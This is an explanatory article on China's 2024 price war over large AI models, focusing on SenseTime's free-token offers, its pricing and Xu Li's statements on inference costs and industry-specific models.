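# Xu Li and SenseTime in China's 2024 price war over large AI models

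## What happened to the price of Chinese AI models in 2024?

SenseTime is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based and listed in Hong Kong. Xu Li, a computer scientist, co-founded it in 2014 and is its chief executive. The company started in computer vision, software that recognises faces, objects and text in images, and later moved into generative AI, which produces text and pictures. It sells a family of large models called SenseNova. Large models are AI models that learn from very broad data and can do many different tasks.

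In May 2024 the price of using large AI models in China collapsed. Within a week ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the e-commerce group Alibaba and the search company Baidu offered models at a few per cent of the going price, or for nothing. All three have other businesses that can pay for these low prices. SenseTime is closer to an independent developer, a company that builds its own large models without a big consumer platform or a general cloud business to pay for them.

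### How providers charge for a model

Business customers often use a large model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model on the provider's computers and receive an answer. The provider charges by the token, a small piece of text. According to Alibaba documentation cited in *大模型为何纷纷降价* (吴 and 崔, 2024), a token is usually one character or word in Chinese, and three or four letters or a short word in English. Providers price input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model writes) separately because the two use their machines differently. Chinese price lists from 2024 mostly quote yuan per thousand tokens, but all prices here are in yuan per million.

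A developer pays to train a model before it has any customers, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference means running the finished model for users, and each request adds to the cost. A provider that charges less than its inference cost loses more money the more its customers use the model. One that charges slightly more covers its chips and electricity but may never earn back the cost of training.

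The cost of running a model depends largely on how many users one chip can serve at once. *从技术路径，纵观国产大模型逆袭之路* (陈 and 王, 2024), a report from the broker Tebon Securities, gives the example of a model with 34 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which fills 68 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia A100 chip. For each user, the chip must also store a cache of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. For a text of 50,000 tokens, this cache takes 11 gigabytes, so the remaining 12 gigabytes have room for only one user. If the cache were a tenth of that size, the same chip could serve ten users.

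### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek, an AI company that belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 May at 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for ERNIE 4.0, its top model. DeepSeek-V2 needed 93.3% less cache than its predecessor, and its maximum output rate was 5.76 times as high. DeepSeek was not obviously losing money at its prices. KrASIA estimated its gross margin at over 70% with the servers at peak load, though few services run at peak load all day.

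Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, followed on 11 May with an 80% cut to its entry-level model. On 15 May ByteDance launched Doubao Pro at an opening price of 0.8 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024) reports that Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud unit Volcano Engine, called it 99.3% cheaper than the industry average, which he gave as 120 yuan. The comparison made headlines, but 120 yuan was exactly the list price of the most expensive models from Alibaba and Baidu. Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 cost 12 yuan and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus cost 20, so Doubao Pro was 93% and 96% cheaper than those two.

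Alibaba responded on 21 May by cutting the prices of nine models. It lowered the input price of Qwen-Long, a model for very long texts, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Alibaba presented this model as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4. Four hours later, Baidu made ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite free. The internet company Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek joined in the next day. The table lists the prices 陈 and 王 collected for the main models.

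| Date | Model | Place in the range | Input, before → after | Output, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | main | new → 1 | new → 2 |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3 Turbo | entry-level | 5 → 1 | 5 → 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro (4K/32K) | main | new → 0.8 | new → 2 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | main | 20 → 0.5 | 20 → 2 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Max | top | 120 → 40 | 120 → 120 |
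| 21 May | Baidu ERNIE Speed and Lite | light | 3–16 → 0 | 6–32 → 0 |
| – | Baidu ERNIE 4.0 | top | 120, no cut | 120, no cut |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-lite | light | 8 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-standard | middle | 10 → 4.5 | 10 → 5 |
| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-pro | top | 100 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark Lite | light | 18 → 0 | 18 → 0 |

*Yuan per million tokens. The ranges for ERNIE Speed and Lite cover versions for shorter and longer texts.*

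Every model that became free was a light one. Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free* reports that Baidu called ERNIE Speed and Lite its "main" models, but Baidu left the prices of ERNIE 3.5 and 4.0 unchanged. Zhipu kept its stronger GLM-4 at 100 yuan. It is unclear whether iFlytek's better model got cheaper. Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up as ByteDance, Alibaba*, reported a price cut to the equivalent of 21 yuan, while 陈 and 王 list iFlytek's Spark 3.5 Max at 21 to 30 yuan both before and after. Qwen-Long and Doubao Pro were the exceptions, capable models sold for almost nothing, and they did the most to change what customers expected to pay.

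The headline percentages also describe input prices, which fell further than output prices. A customer who sent Qwen-Max a million tokens and got a million back paid 240 yuan before 21 May and 160 yuan after it, a saving of one third, although the advertised input cut was two thirds. The same job on Qwen-Long went from 40 yuan to 2.5. The cuts helped customers who feed in long documents and want short answers more than those who generate long texts on a top model.

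### The later rounds

Alibaba and Tencent cut the input prices of their top models in May. Baidu waited about six weeks longer. On 5 July it released ERNIE 4.0 Turbo at 30 yuan for input and 60 for output, respectively a quarter and half of ERNIE 4.0's prices in May, and announced cuts of up to 83% on earlier ERNIE models (Bloomberg Law, *Baidu Upgrades Ernie AI Model, Cuts Pricing Further*, 2024).

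Alibaba moved again on 19 September, with cuts of up to 85% on three main Qwen models and a lowest price of 0.3 yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud sounds the "AI Infrastructure" charge* (2024). The 85% applied to Qwen-Turbo, which the May round had already taken from 8 yuan to 2 for input. On 31 December it was the turn of the models that read images as well as text. Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-VL-Max by 85% to 3 yuan and of Qwen-VL-Plus by 81% to 1.5, and Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs to power AI* (2025) notes that ByteDance had introduced a new Doubao model at 3 yuan less than two weeks earlier. (The slide did not last for ever: by mid-2026 ByteDance was asking 6 yuan for input and 30 for output on Doubao 2.1 Pro, as 环球网 reported, and DeepSeek was raising its prices too.)

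### Why the platforms cut

The companies talked mostly about cost. Tan said that ByteDance had reached its price through technical improvement and was not simply buying revenue with losses. He credited changes to the model's structure, flexible scheduling of computing power across the cloud, and heavy use, which lowers the unit cost of inference (Dong, 2024, *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra low cost Doubao model*). Baidu said the inference cost of its ERNIE models had fallen to 1% of its original level. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September that inference costs had fallen faster than Moore's Law, the rule that computing power doubles about every two years, and promised further price cuts (Yicai Global, *Alibaba’s Cloud Computing Arm to Keep Slashing AI Model Prices, CEO Says*).

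There is good evidence that costs were falling, most clearly from DeepSeek's cache, but falling costs can't explain the timing of the price cuts. Alibaba's inference cost presumably did not drop by 97% in the six days after the Doubao launch. Baidu set its price at zero four hours after Alibaba's announcement, though no engineering can reduce the cost of a call to zero.

Competition for users fits the timing better. In *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析*, an analysis from the Chinese think tank CCID, 王 and 王 (2024) argue that several models had reached about the same ability, so providers could no longer win customers on quality and turned to price. This is known as commoditization, in which buyers treat rival products as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. 王 and 王 compare the cuts to the subsidy wars that Chinese ride-hailing and food-delivery companies had fought about a decade earlier, which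 were won by the companies that could afford to lose money longest.

Companies in this contest value users for more than their fees, because users' questions and reactions are data for improving the model. 陈 and 王 describe a loop in which low prices attract developers, whose applications produce data and show where the model falls short, and a better model then keeps the developers from leaving. The last step is doubtful, because a customer who came for a price of 0.5 yuan has an obvious reason to leave when a competitor offers 0.3, unless something other than the model keeps them.

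ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also sell cloud services, renting out computing power, storage and software over the internet. According to CCID, Baidu let customers of its model platform call some models for free and charged by use for nearly everything around them. If a retailer builds a customer-service assistant on one of the free models, the assistant's answers cost nothing, but the retailer pays to adapt the model to its own products, host the adapted version, test it, manage the data and connect outside tools. Those charges can grow as the assistant is used more. KrASIA calls the model a "storefront" for cloud services. On that view, the loss on a free model is a marketing expense that the provider can set against everything else the customer buys.

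The cloud companies had reason to use cheap models to attract customers in 2024. Alibaba Cloud's revenue had grown by only 3% in its latest quarter, to 25.6 billion yuan, and Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) presents the May cuts as a way out of that slump. State telecom companies were also taking cloud customers from the internet groups, and Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) directly links this competition to the cheap models. Alibaba had already cut prices on more than 100 ordinary cloud products by 20% to 55% on 29 February. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud slashes price of LLM assess for third time since February* (2025) counts those reductions, made before any model got cheaper, as the first round of the year's cuts.

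The three motives are compatible, and nobody outside these companies can say how much each one mattered. The cloud motive matters most for a company like SenseTime because independent developers have the most trouble copying it. Any company with good engineers can lower its inference costs, as DeepSeek showed, but only a company with something else to sell can also charge its model customers for that. SenseTime had a little of this advantage because it rents out computing power from its own infrastructure, SenseCore. It responded to the price war by offering free tokens.

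王 and 王 expected start-ups to suffer whether or not they cut prices. Those that matched the cuts would use up their cash, and those that didn't would lose customers to the platforms and then find it harder to raise money. Most kept their prices in May and June, including Baichuan, Moonshot and 01.AI, whose list prices were between 12 and 100 yuan. In the longer term, the CCID analysts expected cheaper experiments to lead to more applications, and the rental of computing power for AI to grow fast.

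### How much it mattered to buyers

In August, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote in a paper for the research firm Gartner, *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, that the API cuts would have a "very limited" effect on enterprises in the short term. They cited the narrow choice of ways to deploy the models, the early stage of adoption, and cost structures that companies could not quickly change. They also expected companies to move their AI gradually from their own premises to the cloud, which helps to explain the first reason, since a business that runs a model on its own servers pays no API fee and saves nothing when that fee falls. The CCID analysis supports the same conclusion, because the cuts did not change the prices of fine-tuning, training and deployment.

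The platforms' usage figures are weak evidence against Gartner's view. Average daily token use per business customer of Doubao rose 22-fold between 15 May and late July, according to 万 (2024), in *火山引擎AI创新巡展大会携手川渝企业探索AI转型新机遇*. Alibaba Cloud (2024) reported that customers for Alibaba's models rose from 90,000 in May to more than 300,000 in September. Both figures come from the sellers, and neither measures what Gartner was asking about. Tokens are so cheap at these prices that a customer can use 22 times as many with little change in its total AI spending or the way it works.

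The price cuts were not obviously good for the sellers. Qwen-Long's input price fell by a factor of 40, so Alibaba had to sell 40 times as many input tokens to bring in the same revenue from them. According to a press count that 陈 and 王 cite, use of the big companies' main models grew between a few times and a little over ten times in the first month after the cuts.

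## How did SenseTime change its own prices?

SenseTime's main offer of 2024 came on the evening of 25 June, five weeks after Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices. Under "Project $0 Go", every company that newly registered on the SenseNova platform got 50 million free tokens and free advice on moving its software from another provider's API. A press release published in July with SenseTime's next model, SenseNova 5.5, describes the offer as being for those "migrating from the OpenAI platform" (SenseTime, 2024). But Xu Li said that month that all new users would get free onboarding, migration and training, and that OpenAI's users would also get consultants, according to *SenseTime Sinks Despite Chinese AI Firm Launching Updated LLM* (Liu, 2024).

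### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

OpenAI had never officially sold API access in China. Lu explains in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that its list of supported countries and territories left out both mainland China and Hong Kong. Developers there used the API anyway, often through virtual private networks, which hide where a request comes from. OpenAI blocked the requests it detected but enforced the rule lightly, according to a Securities Times report cited in *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. In late June 2024, it told developers by email that it would take further measures against this traffic from 9 July. It gave no specific reason, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that neither government had forced the decision.

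Chinese companies with products built on OpenAI's models therefore had about two weeks to find a replacement. Business customers usually stay with a model because switching is a nuisance, but these had no choice, so Chinese developers competed for them. Nearly ten other developers joined Alibaba in making offers, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. The table compares SenseTime's offer with five others.

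| Provider | Free tokens | Other terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenseTime | 50 million | Migration advice and training |
| Baidu | 50 million on ERNIE 3.5, plus an amount equal to the customer's OpenAI use | Migration tool and expert help, until 25 July |
| Zhipu | 50 million on GLM-4 and 100 million on the cheaper GLM-4 Air | – |
| Tencent Cloud | 100 million | New users only, until the end of July |
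| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million on Qwen-Plus | Migration service |
| 01.AI | – | Half-price plan for OpenAI users |

*Baidu's terms and 01.AI's plan are from Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*, and Tencent's offer is from Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.*

The date of the offer and the help with migration suggest that SenseTime was reacting more to OpenAI than to ByteDance. Free tokens also suited a company with less money than the platforms, because 50 million tokens per new customer was a one-off cost with a known limit, while a lower list price would have reduced revenue from every existing customer for as long as it lasted.

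### What 50 million tokens were worth

Fifty million input tokens cost 40 yuan at Doubao Pro's price of 0.8 yuan per million, and 25 yuan at Qwen-Long's price of 0.5 yuan. The gift was worth more at SenseTime's own prices, listed in its *Tokens Postpaid*.

| SenseNova model | Input | Output | 50 million input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SenseChat-5 | 40 (limited-time offer) | 100 | 2,000 yuan |
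| SenseChat-5-Cantonese | 27 | 27 | 1,350 yuan |
| SenseChat | 12 | 12 | 600 yuan |
| SenseChat-Turbo | 2 (limited-time offer) | 5 | 100 yuan |

*Input and output prices in yuan per million tokens.*

SenseTime did not name the model when it announced the package, so at its own prices the free tokens were worth between 100 and 2,000 yuan if the customer used them all for input, and up to 5,000 yuan if the customer could use them all for SenseChat-5's output. At Baidu's and Zhipu's own prices, Baidu's 50 million ERNIE 3.5 tokens were worth 600 yuan, and the GLM-4 part of Zhipu's offer was worth 5,000 yuan. But a customer who only needed a capable model could buy the same volume from ByteDance for 40 yuan.

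The package's 50 million tokens would also not last long in a busy product. A customer-service assistant handling 10,000 requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would use them up in five days. A small pilot with 100 such requests a day could run for well over a year. The package was big enough for a company to try SenseNova properly, but it would hardly change the annual budget of a company that already had many users.

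Moving to a new model takes more work than changing the address to which the software sends its requests. Engineers have usually adjusted their prompts (the written instructions to the model) to suit one model, and the same prompts can give worse answers on another. They have to test the new model on their own cases and rewrite the prompts that fail. If they fine-tuned the old model, meaning they trained it further on their own data, they must do the same with the new one. A search system that stores documents as vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, has to process every document again with the new provider's software.

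SenseTime offered help with at least part of this, giving new customers their own "relocation advisers" and training for the move from OpenAI to SenseNova, according to 新浪科技's *Sensetime announced the release of a large model 0 yuan purchase plan*. Even a few hours of an engineer's time cost more than 40 yuan, so the help was probably worth more to most customers than the tokens. Baidu's terms support this. It gave away tokens, and TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* reported that it advertised free migration but charged for further training, prompt tuning and custom development. However, Pandaily lists free fine-tuning among Baidu's gifts, so the line between free and paid training is unclear.

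OpenAI's own prices mattered little in this choice, because after 9 July its customers in China could no longer count on buying from it, and the realistic alternatives were other Chinese models. Migration help did not set SenseTime apart, since Baidu and Alibaba also offered it, and Zhipu gave away three times as many tokens as SenseTime did. It is unclear how many customers the scheme won. SenseTime said in July that more than 3,000 government and corporate customers were using SenseNova, but that total includes those who joined before the scheme began.

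### Did SenseTime cut its list prices?

SenseTime probably cut its prices, but the size of the cut is unknown because no SenseNova price list from before May 2024 seems to be public. The available price list is undated. It most likely comes from 2024, because version 5 is marked as the latest, and SenseTime released that version in April 2024 and version 5.5 in July. The "limited-time" labels on SenseChat-5 and SenseChat-Turbo imply that their normal input prices were higher.

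SenseTime charged 40 yuan for input to SenseChat-5, the same as Alibaba charged for Qwen-Max after its May cut. SenseChat's price of 12 yuan matched that of Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. SenseTime seems to have priced its models against the platforms' better ones and not tried to match Doubao Pro, which cost a fiftieth as much as SenseChat-5 for input. Only its image-reading model and its speech software were free, both as limited-time trials.

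The Cantonese model was part of SenseTime's offer to businesses in Hong Kong, where OpenAI's block also applied. SenseTime promoted the model's handling of local slang and conversational habits. Its price of 27 yuan was lower than SenseChat-5's but still more than 30 times Doubao Pro's price for input. SenseTime may have been able to charge that much because buyers who need good Cantonese have fewer models to choose from.

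### A model on the customer's device

With SenseNova 5.5, SenseTime also offered a small model that runs on the customer's own device, such as a phone, tablet or car computer. Prices started at 9.90 yuan per device a year. SenseTime said it already had more than 150 commercial customers for such models. The new version of the small model, SenseChat Lite-5.5, produced 90.2 words per second, 15% more than the April version.

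When a phone runs the model, the phone's chip does the computing and its owner pays for the electricity. SenseTime still has to develop and support the model, but each extra request adds almost nothing to its costs. Heavy use therefore poses little financial risk to SenseTime, even at a very low price.

A small model can't do everything, so SenseTime split the work between the device (the edge) and its servers. It described SenseNova 5.5 as a "hybrid cloud-edge" design intended to reduce inference costs. Suppose a phone answers eight of every ten requests itself and passes on the two hardest. SenseTime's servers then receive 80% fewer requests, but hard requests tend to be long. If each needs five times as many tokens as an easy one, the servers still process ten of every eighteen tokens, and the saving is 44%. SenseTime's release gives no figures for the split or the saving.

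For light use, the device model's annual fee of 9.90 yuan was more than a customer would spend on a cloud model. SenseChat-Turbo cost 7 yuan for one million tokens in and one million out, so 9.90 yuan would buy about 3,900 tokens each way per day for a year. On Doubao Pro it would buy about 9,700. Someone who asks a phone for an occasional summary uses far less than either amount. The device model made more sense for products in constant use, or for manufacturers that wanted a fixed cost, quick responses or a feature that works without a connection.

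### Free DeepSeek tokens and vouchers in 2025

From 8 February 2025 SenseTime offered the models of another company, DeepSeek, on SenseCore, its computing infrastructure, with 10 million free tokens per customer to use within three months, the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报 reported. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January and allowed anyone to run it. The same article gives DeepSeek's own input price as 1 yuan per million tokens, so the free tokens were worth about 10 yuan.

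The amount is trivial, but the offer changed what SenseTime was selling. A customer who runs DeepSeek on SenseCore pays SenseTime for computing and nothing for SenseNova. Hosting lets SenseTime earn something from companies that prefer a competitor's model. It also puts SenseTime in direct competition with every other cloud provider that hosts the same model, and the hosts differ in little besides price and service.

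SenseTime spent more on its next offer. In April 2025 it announced vouchers worth 100 million yuan for companies in robotics, AI-generated content and other industries. They covered expert advice, model training and inference tests, according to the Chinese technology site ijiwei. The sum would pay for 50,000 of the 2024 token packages at SenseChat-5's price, or 2.5 million at Doubao Pro's. The vouchers probably cost SenseTime less than their face value, because customers could spend them only on its own services, which ran partly on machines that might otherwise have stood idle. Vouchers for training and advice also encourage customers to build on SenseCore, which makes them harder to lure away than customers who only call a model.

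### How cheap were the later models?

SenseTime presented SenseNova V6, also released in April 2025, as a model with the "lowest cost in the industry", in the words of China Daily's *SenseTime unveils large model SenseNova V6* (2025). In *Chinese AI firm SenseTime bets on multimodal models to stand out*, Cao reports the narrower claim that V6 was the most cost-effective option for inference. The most cost-effective model is not necessarily the cheapest, since it may be good value for its quality and still cost more per token than a weaker competitor. SenseTime also said that SenseCore could now run multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, at the same inference cost as text models.

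The only prices available for a rough check come from a reseller, 302.AI. It lists *SenseChat-5* at 6.60 dollars per million input tokens and *SenseNova-V6-Pro* at 0.55 dollars, a drop of 92% in about a year. That fits the general fall in Chinese prices, though a reseller adds its own margin. V6's price is around 4 yuan, while Alibaba had been selling Qwen-VL-Plus, which also reads images, at 1.5 yuan since December. If the reseller's price is close to SenseTime's own, V6 was not the cheapest model per token. It may still have been the best value, but nobody can judge that without knowing how SenseTime measured value.

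SenseTime's claim about SenseNova U1, a 2026 model that both understands and produces images, is more specific. Lin Dahua, SenseTime's co-founder and chief scientist, said it costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's image-generation model, Hong reported, citing CNBC. It isn't clear whether Lin meant the price to customers or the cost of running the model. He conceded that OpenAI's results are more sophisticated but argued that most work doesn't need a top model. SenseTime has also made the smaller U1 Lite models open source, so customers with suitable machines can run them without paying SenseTime.

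By then some competitors were raising prices, including Zhipu and the cloud units of Alibaba and Baidu, according to Hong. SenseTime was still giving usage away. In May 2026 it launched the Token Plan, which measures usage in calls, not tokens. Developers got 1,500 free calls every five hours for the first month, or up to 216,000 calls in 30 days. At 1,000 tokens per call, that would be more than four times the 2024 package. SenseTime promised to add Lite and Pro tiers later.

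SenseTime says SenseNova 6.7 Flash-Lite, one of the models in the plan, uses up to 60% fewer tokens than text-only systems when it searches for information. When customers have a fixed number of calls, SenseTime keeps the saving from using fewer tokens. Charging by the token would pass that saving on to customers through lower bills, which would reduce SenseTime's revenue.

In June the company told shareholders that enterprise token use had grown sevenfold within a month of the launch, according to 东方财富网's *商汤：企业级Token单月使用量增长7倍* (2026). Because the plan started with a free month, the figure is weak evidence of how much usage customers would pay for. SenseTime has kept adding models to the plan, most recently SenseNova 6.8 Flash, which 新智元's *国产Flash王炸实测！彻底终结AI「半成品」，偷偷帮我排了大项目的雷* (2026) reviewed in November.

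## What did Xu Li say about competing when models are cheap?

Searches in Chinese and English turned up no remark by Xu Li from 2024 about the price war itself, so his view of it can only be inferred from what he said that year about costs, infrastructure and differentiation. He had at least one good occasion to comment, when he spoke in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in the newspaper Wen Hui Bao that more and more companies there were discussing the price war and ways to make a profit.

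### July 2024: reasoning for particular industries

At the conference, Xu Li said AI was still far from its "super moment" because it had not yet reached deep into most industries. Liu (2024), in *SenseTime wants to create "Super Moment"*, connects this remark with SenseTime's decision to focus on model quality. Xu Li did not apply it to prices, but if he was right about adoption, a price cut could not win many business customers quickly. Gartner's analysts reached the same conclusion that August.

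Xu also said at the conference that the key to success and differentiation in China was constructing "high-level thinking logic based on synthetic data in vertical industries", according to *China's AI competition deepens as SenseTime, Alibaba claim progress at AI show* (Cao and Jiang, 2024). A vertical industry is a single line of business, such as banking or medicine. Synthetic data is computer-generated training material.

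For example, a bank's files may show that it refused a loan, but they seldom contain every step of the reasoning. A developer can have a model write out many possible chains of reasoning, keep the ones that reach the right decision, and train the next model on those. Liu reports that SenseTime used a large amount of synthesized reasoning of this general kind to train SenseNova 5.5. In a later interview with the South China Morning Post, Xu Li gave another reason to look beyond ordinary text, saying that developers had nearly exhausted what they could collect from the internet.

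Synthetic data alone is a weak defence against competitors, since Alibaba and ByteDance can generate it too. Real cases from the industry and experts who can tell good reasoning from bad are scarce. SenseTime's customers in 2024 included Bank of China and Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital, but selling to a hospital does not automatically give a developer the right to train on its records.

### August 2024: infrastructure and lower costs

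Xu Li came closest to discussing price on 27 August, when the company published its half-year results. In the press release, he credited the "deep synergy" between SenseTime's infrastructure and its large models with faster development and lower inference costs, "putting us ahead in a fiercely competitive market" (SenseTime, 2024). The Chinese version of his statement also lists a low-cost design for inference among SenseTime's unique advantages, alongside multimodal models and live video interaction (uSMART's *商湯2024上半年收入17.4億元,生成式AI收入大幅增長256%* (2024)). On the results call, he talked about a wider range of customers and a 400% rise in SenseNova's usage, according to Yicai's report, *China's SenseTime Sinks Despite Shrinking First-Half Loss 21% on Generative AI Services* (Xu, 2024).

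In the chairman's statement of its interim report, *2024中期報告* (2024), SenseTime said that a new design let it answer four times as many requests per second with the same computing power and electricity cost. It was also trying to keep more than 80% of the capacity in its largest clusters busy. An idle chip costs almost as much to own as a busy one, so a company that raised utilisation from, say, 50% to 80% would cut its hardware cost per token by 37.5%. Owning the infrastructure helps because the same engineers can adjust the model, the software and the machines together, and can move chips between training and inference as demand changes.

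As chairman and chief executive, Xu Li was responsible for this text, but it is weaker evidence of his own thinking than a direct quotation. The English business review in SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2024* (2024) uses the same wording without the chairman's heading.

The chairman's statement in SenseTime's annual report, *2024年報*, sets the goals of cutting training and inference costs by at least a factor of ten every year and building clearly differentiated products for robotics and other industries. It also shows a problem with the August claim. SenseTime reported that costs across the whole industry had fallen at least tenfold in a year and that it had cut its own inference cost by about a factor of ten, which would only have kept it level with everyone else.

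SenseTime made one direct comparison in the annual report, saying its system processed over 15% more text than leading providers' systems when running DeepSeek R1. With the same hardware at the same price, this would make each token about 13% cheaper to produce. The saving is useful but small compared with the price gap between SenseChat-5 and Doubao Pro.

### The problem behind his remarks

Xu Li's two themes make most sense as answers to commoditization, a problem he did not spell out in these statements. When models are interchangeable, each developer has to match the cheapest offer, so prices fall towards the running cost and leave little or nothing to pay for training. A developer can still pay for training if it runs its models more cheaply than its competitors, sells something they can't easily copy, or brings in money from elsewhere.

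| Step in the argument | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Buyers treat competing models as interchangeable | Commoditization argument, not Xu Li's 2024 remarks |
| Prices fall towards the running cost, and training goes unpaid | Commoditization argument, not Xu Li's 2024 remarks |
| Lower inference costs put a developer ahead | Xu Li, August 2024 |
| Reasoning for particular industries sets a developer apart | Xu Li, July 2024 |
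| Other income can pay for cheap models | Inference from what SenseTime did |

SenseTime rented computing power to outside customers, including leading start-ups that were building their own large models, so it could earn something from a competitor's growth. But in August Xu Li presented its computing infrastructure as a way to make SenseNova better and cheaper to run, and did not suggest that rent from other companies would cover losses on tokens.

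In December he announced a reorganisation called "1+X", which Du and Yu (2025) describe in *Why China's Four Dragons of AI Vision in Vertical Fields Have Fallen Behind*. The "1" was generative AI, including SenseCore. The "X" stood for businesses such as smart cars, household robots and healthcare, which would separate from the core and raise their own money. Five had done so by early 2025, according to the annual report. The reorganisation freed money and attention for large models, which fits the argument, although Xu Li is not on record as connecting it with the price war. A person familiar with SenseTime's investment business told Du and Yu that the company should have broken itself up much earlier.

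### How many tokens pay for a model?

The lower the price, the more a developer has to sell to recover its training costs. Take a hypothetical developer that has spent 100 million yuan training a model that costs 0.4 yuan per million tokens to run. If it charges 0.5 yuan per million tokens, it keeps 0.1 yuan and has to sell a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion) to recover the training cost. If it can charge 20 yuan, it has to sell about 5 trillion.

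SenseTime's office and coding assistants processed more than 3.5 billion tokens a day, according to the annual report. The table uses that volume and also shows what happens if the developer cuts its running cost by three quarters.

| Price | Running cost | Tokens needed | Time at 3.5 billion a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1,000 trillion | 783 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 250 trillion | 196 years |
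| 20 | 0.4 | 5.1 trillion | 4.0 years |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5.0 trillion | 3.9 years |

*Hypothetical prices and running costs in yuan per million tokens.*

Cheaper inference makes a big difference to a developer that sells at 0.5 yuan but almost none to one that sells at 20 yuan. So the advantage Xu Li claimed in August is most valuable in a price war, while the one he described in July is a way to avoid one. The lower running cost also helps only until competitors can match it. They can then charge 0.15 yuan, and the developer loses its advantage.

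Even four years is too long to earn back the cost of training most models. SenseTime replaced SenseNova 5.0 with 5.5 after less than three months. Some of the work on one model carries over to the next, but a developer generally has to recover the training cost quickly or find someone else to pay it.

Much higher volumes are the best answer to this discouraging arithmetic. SenseCore was handling 2.4 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, and at that rate a quadrillion takes about fourteen months. (The figure includes work for four outside model developers, so SenseNova's own volume was lower.) *LLM price war may lead to 'catfish effect'* (Li, 2025) quotes Zhang Tong, an analyst at Gartner, as saying that "low pricing doesn't mean losses" because providers can do more with less. That is true of running costs, but a profit on every request can still be far too small to pay for training.

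### Why it can be bad to set a price first

A price war is harder on the developer that must set its price first. Suppose two developers sell models for translation and coding, and customers buy equal amounts of translation and coding. The second developer's model is just as good at translation but slightly worse at coding, so customers will use it for coding only if it is more than 10% cheaper. Each developer charges the same price for both uses and spends 0.4 yuan per million tokens to run its model.

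If the first developer charges 10 yuan, the second has two sensible choices. It can charge just under 10 and win translation, for a margin of about 9.6 yuan. Or it can charge just under 9 and win both tasks, for about 8.6 yuan on each, or 17.2 in total. It chooses the lower price, and the first developer earns nothing, even though its model is at least as good at everything.

The first developer can keep the coding business only by cutting its price below 0.5 yuan. At exactly 0.5, the second developer earns 0.1 yuan whether it sells only translation or undercuts again and earns 0.05 on each of the two tasks. Just below 0.5, the second developer earns more by staying out of coding. The first developer's margin is then so thin that it needs to sell more than a quadrillion tokens to pay for 100 million yuan of training. If running a model cost nothing, the first developer could not keep the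 coding business at any price.

The result changes if the models differ more. Suppose customers would accept the second model for coding only at a discount of more than 70%. Its owner would have to charge just under 3 yuan to win both tasks, for a total margin of 5.2 yuan, compared with 9.6 yuan from translation alone. So it leaves coding to the first developer, which can keep charging 10 yuan. If the two tasks are the same size, this happens once the required discount exceeds about half. This is a good argument for Xu Li's July position, though he didn't make it. A developer that specialises in an industry has to be so much better there that a competitor would lose too much revenue elsewhere by cutting its price enough to offer the same value.

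The events of May 2024 only partly fit this picture. ByteDance had seen DeepSeek's price when it set its own, and Alibaba had seen both. But real developers can change their prices within hours, so setting a price first is not a permanent disadvantage. They also sell several models at different prices, so they can cut prices to keep one kind of customer without discounting for everyone else.

### Other executives on the price war

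Other heads of Chinese AI companies were more direct. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, told the same Shanghai conference on 4 July that the price war did not follow normal business logic and would not last, according to Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024). He accepted that better technology and falling costs had mainly caused the lower prices, but thought that cutting prices too far did no good. He argued that developers should offer a better service, and that users who created value with it would pay some of that value back.

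Zhipu had itself been one of the first to cut a price in May. The best reply to Zhang is that selling a model at a loss can be normal business for a company that also sells cloud services, and Alibaba was still cutting prices in December. Zhang's prediction looks better over two years, since some prices, including Zhipu's, were rising by 2026.

In June, before Zhang made those remarks, executives of leading Chinese start-ups told a conference in Beijing that the price war would greatly speed up the launch of more advanced Chinese models, according to Cheng (2024) in *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*. Competition does push developers to improve, but it also takes away the revenue that an independent developer needs to train its next model. The effect the executives predicted therefore depends on investors or a parent company being willing to pay.

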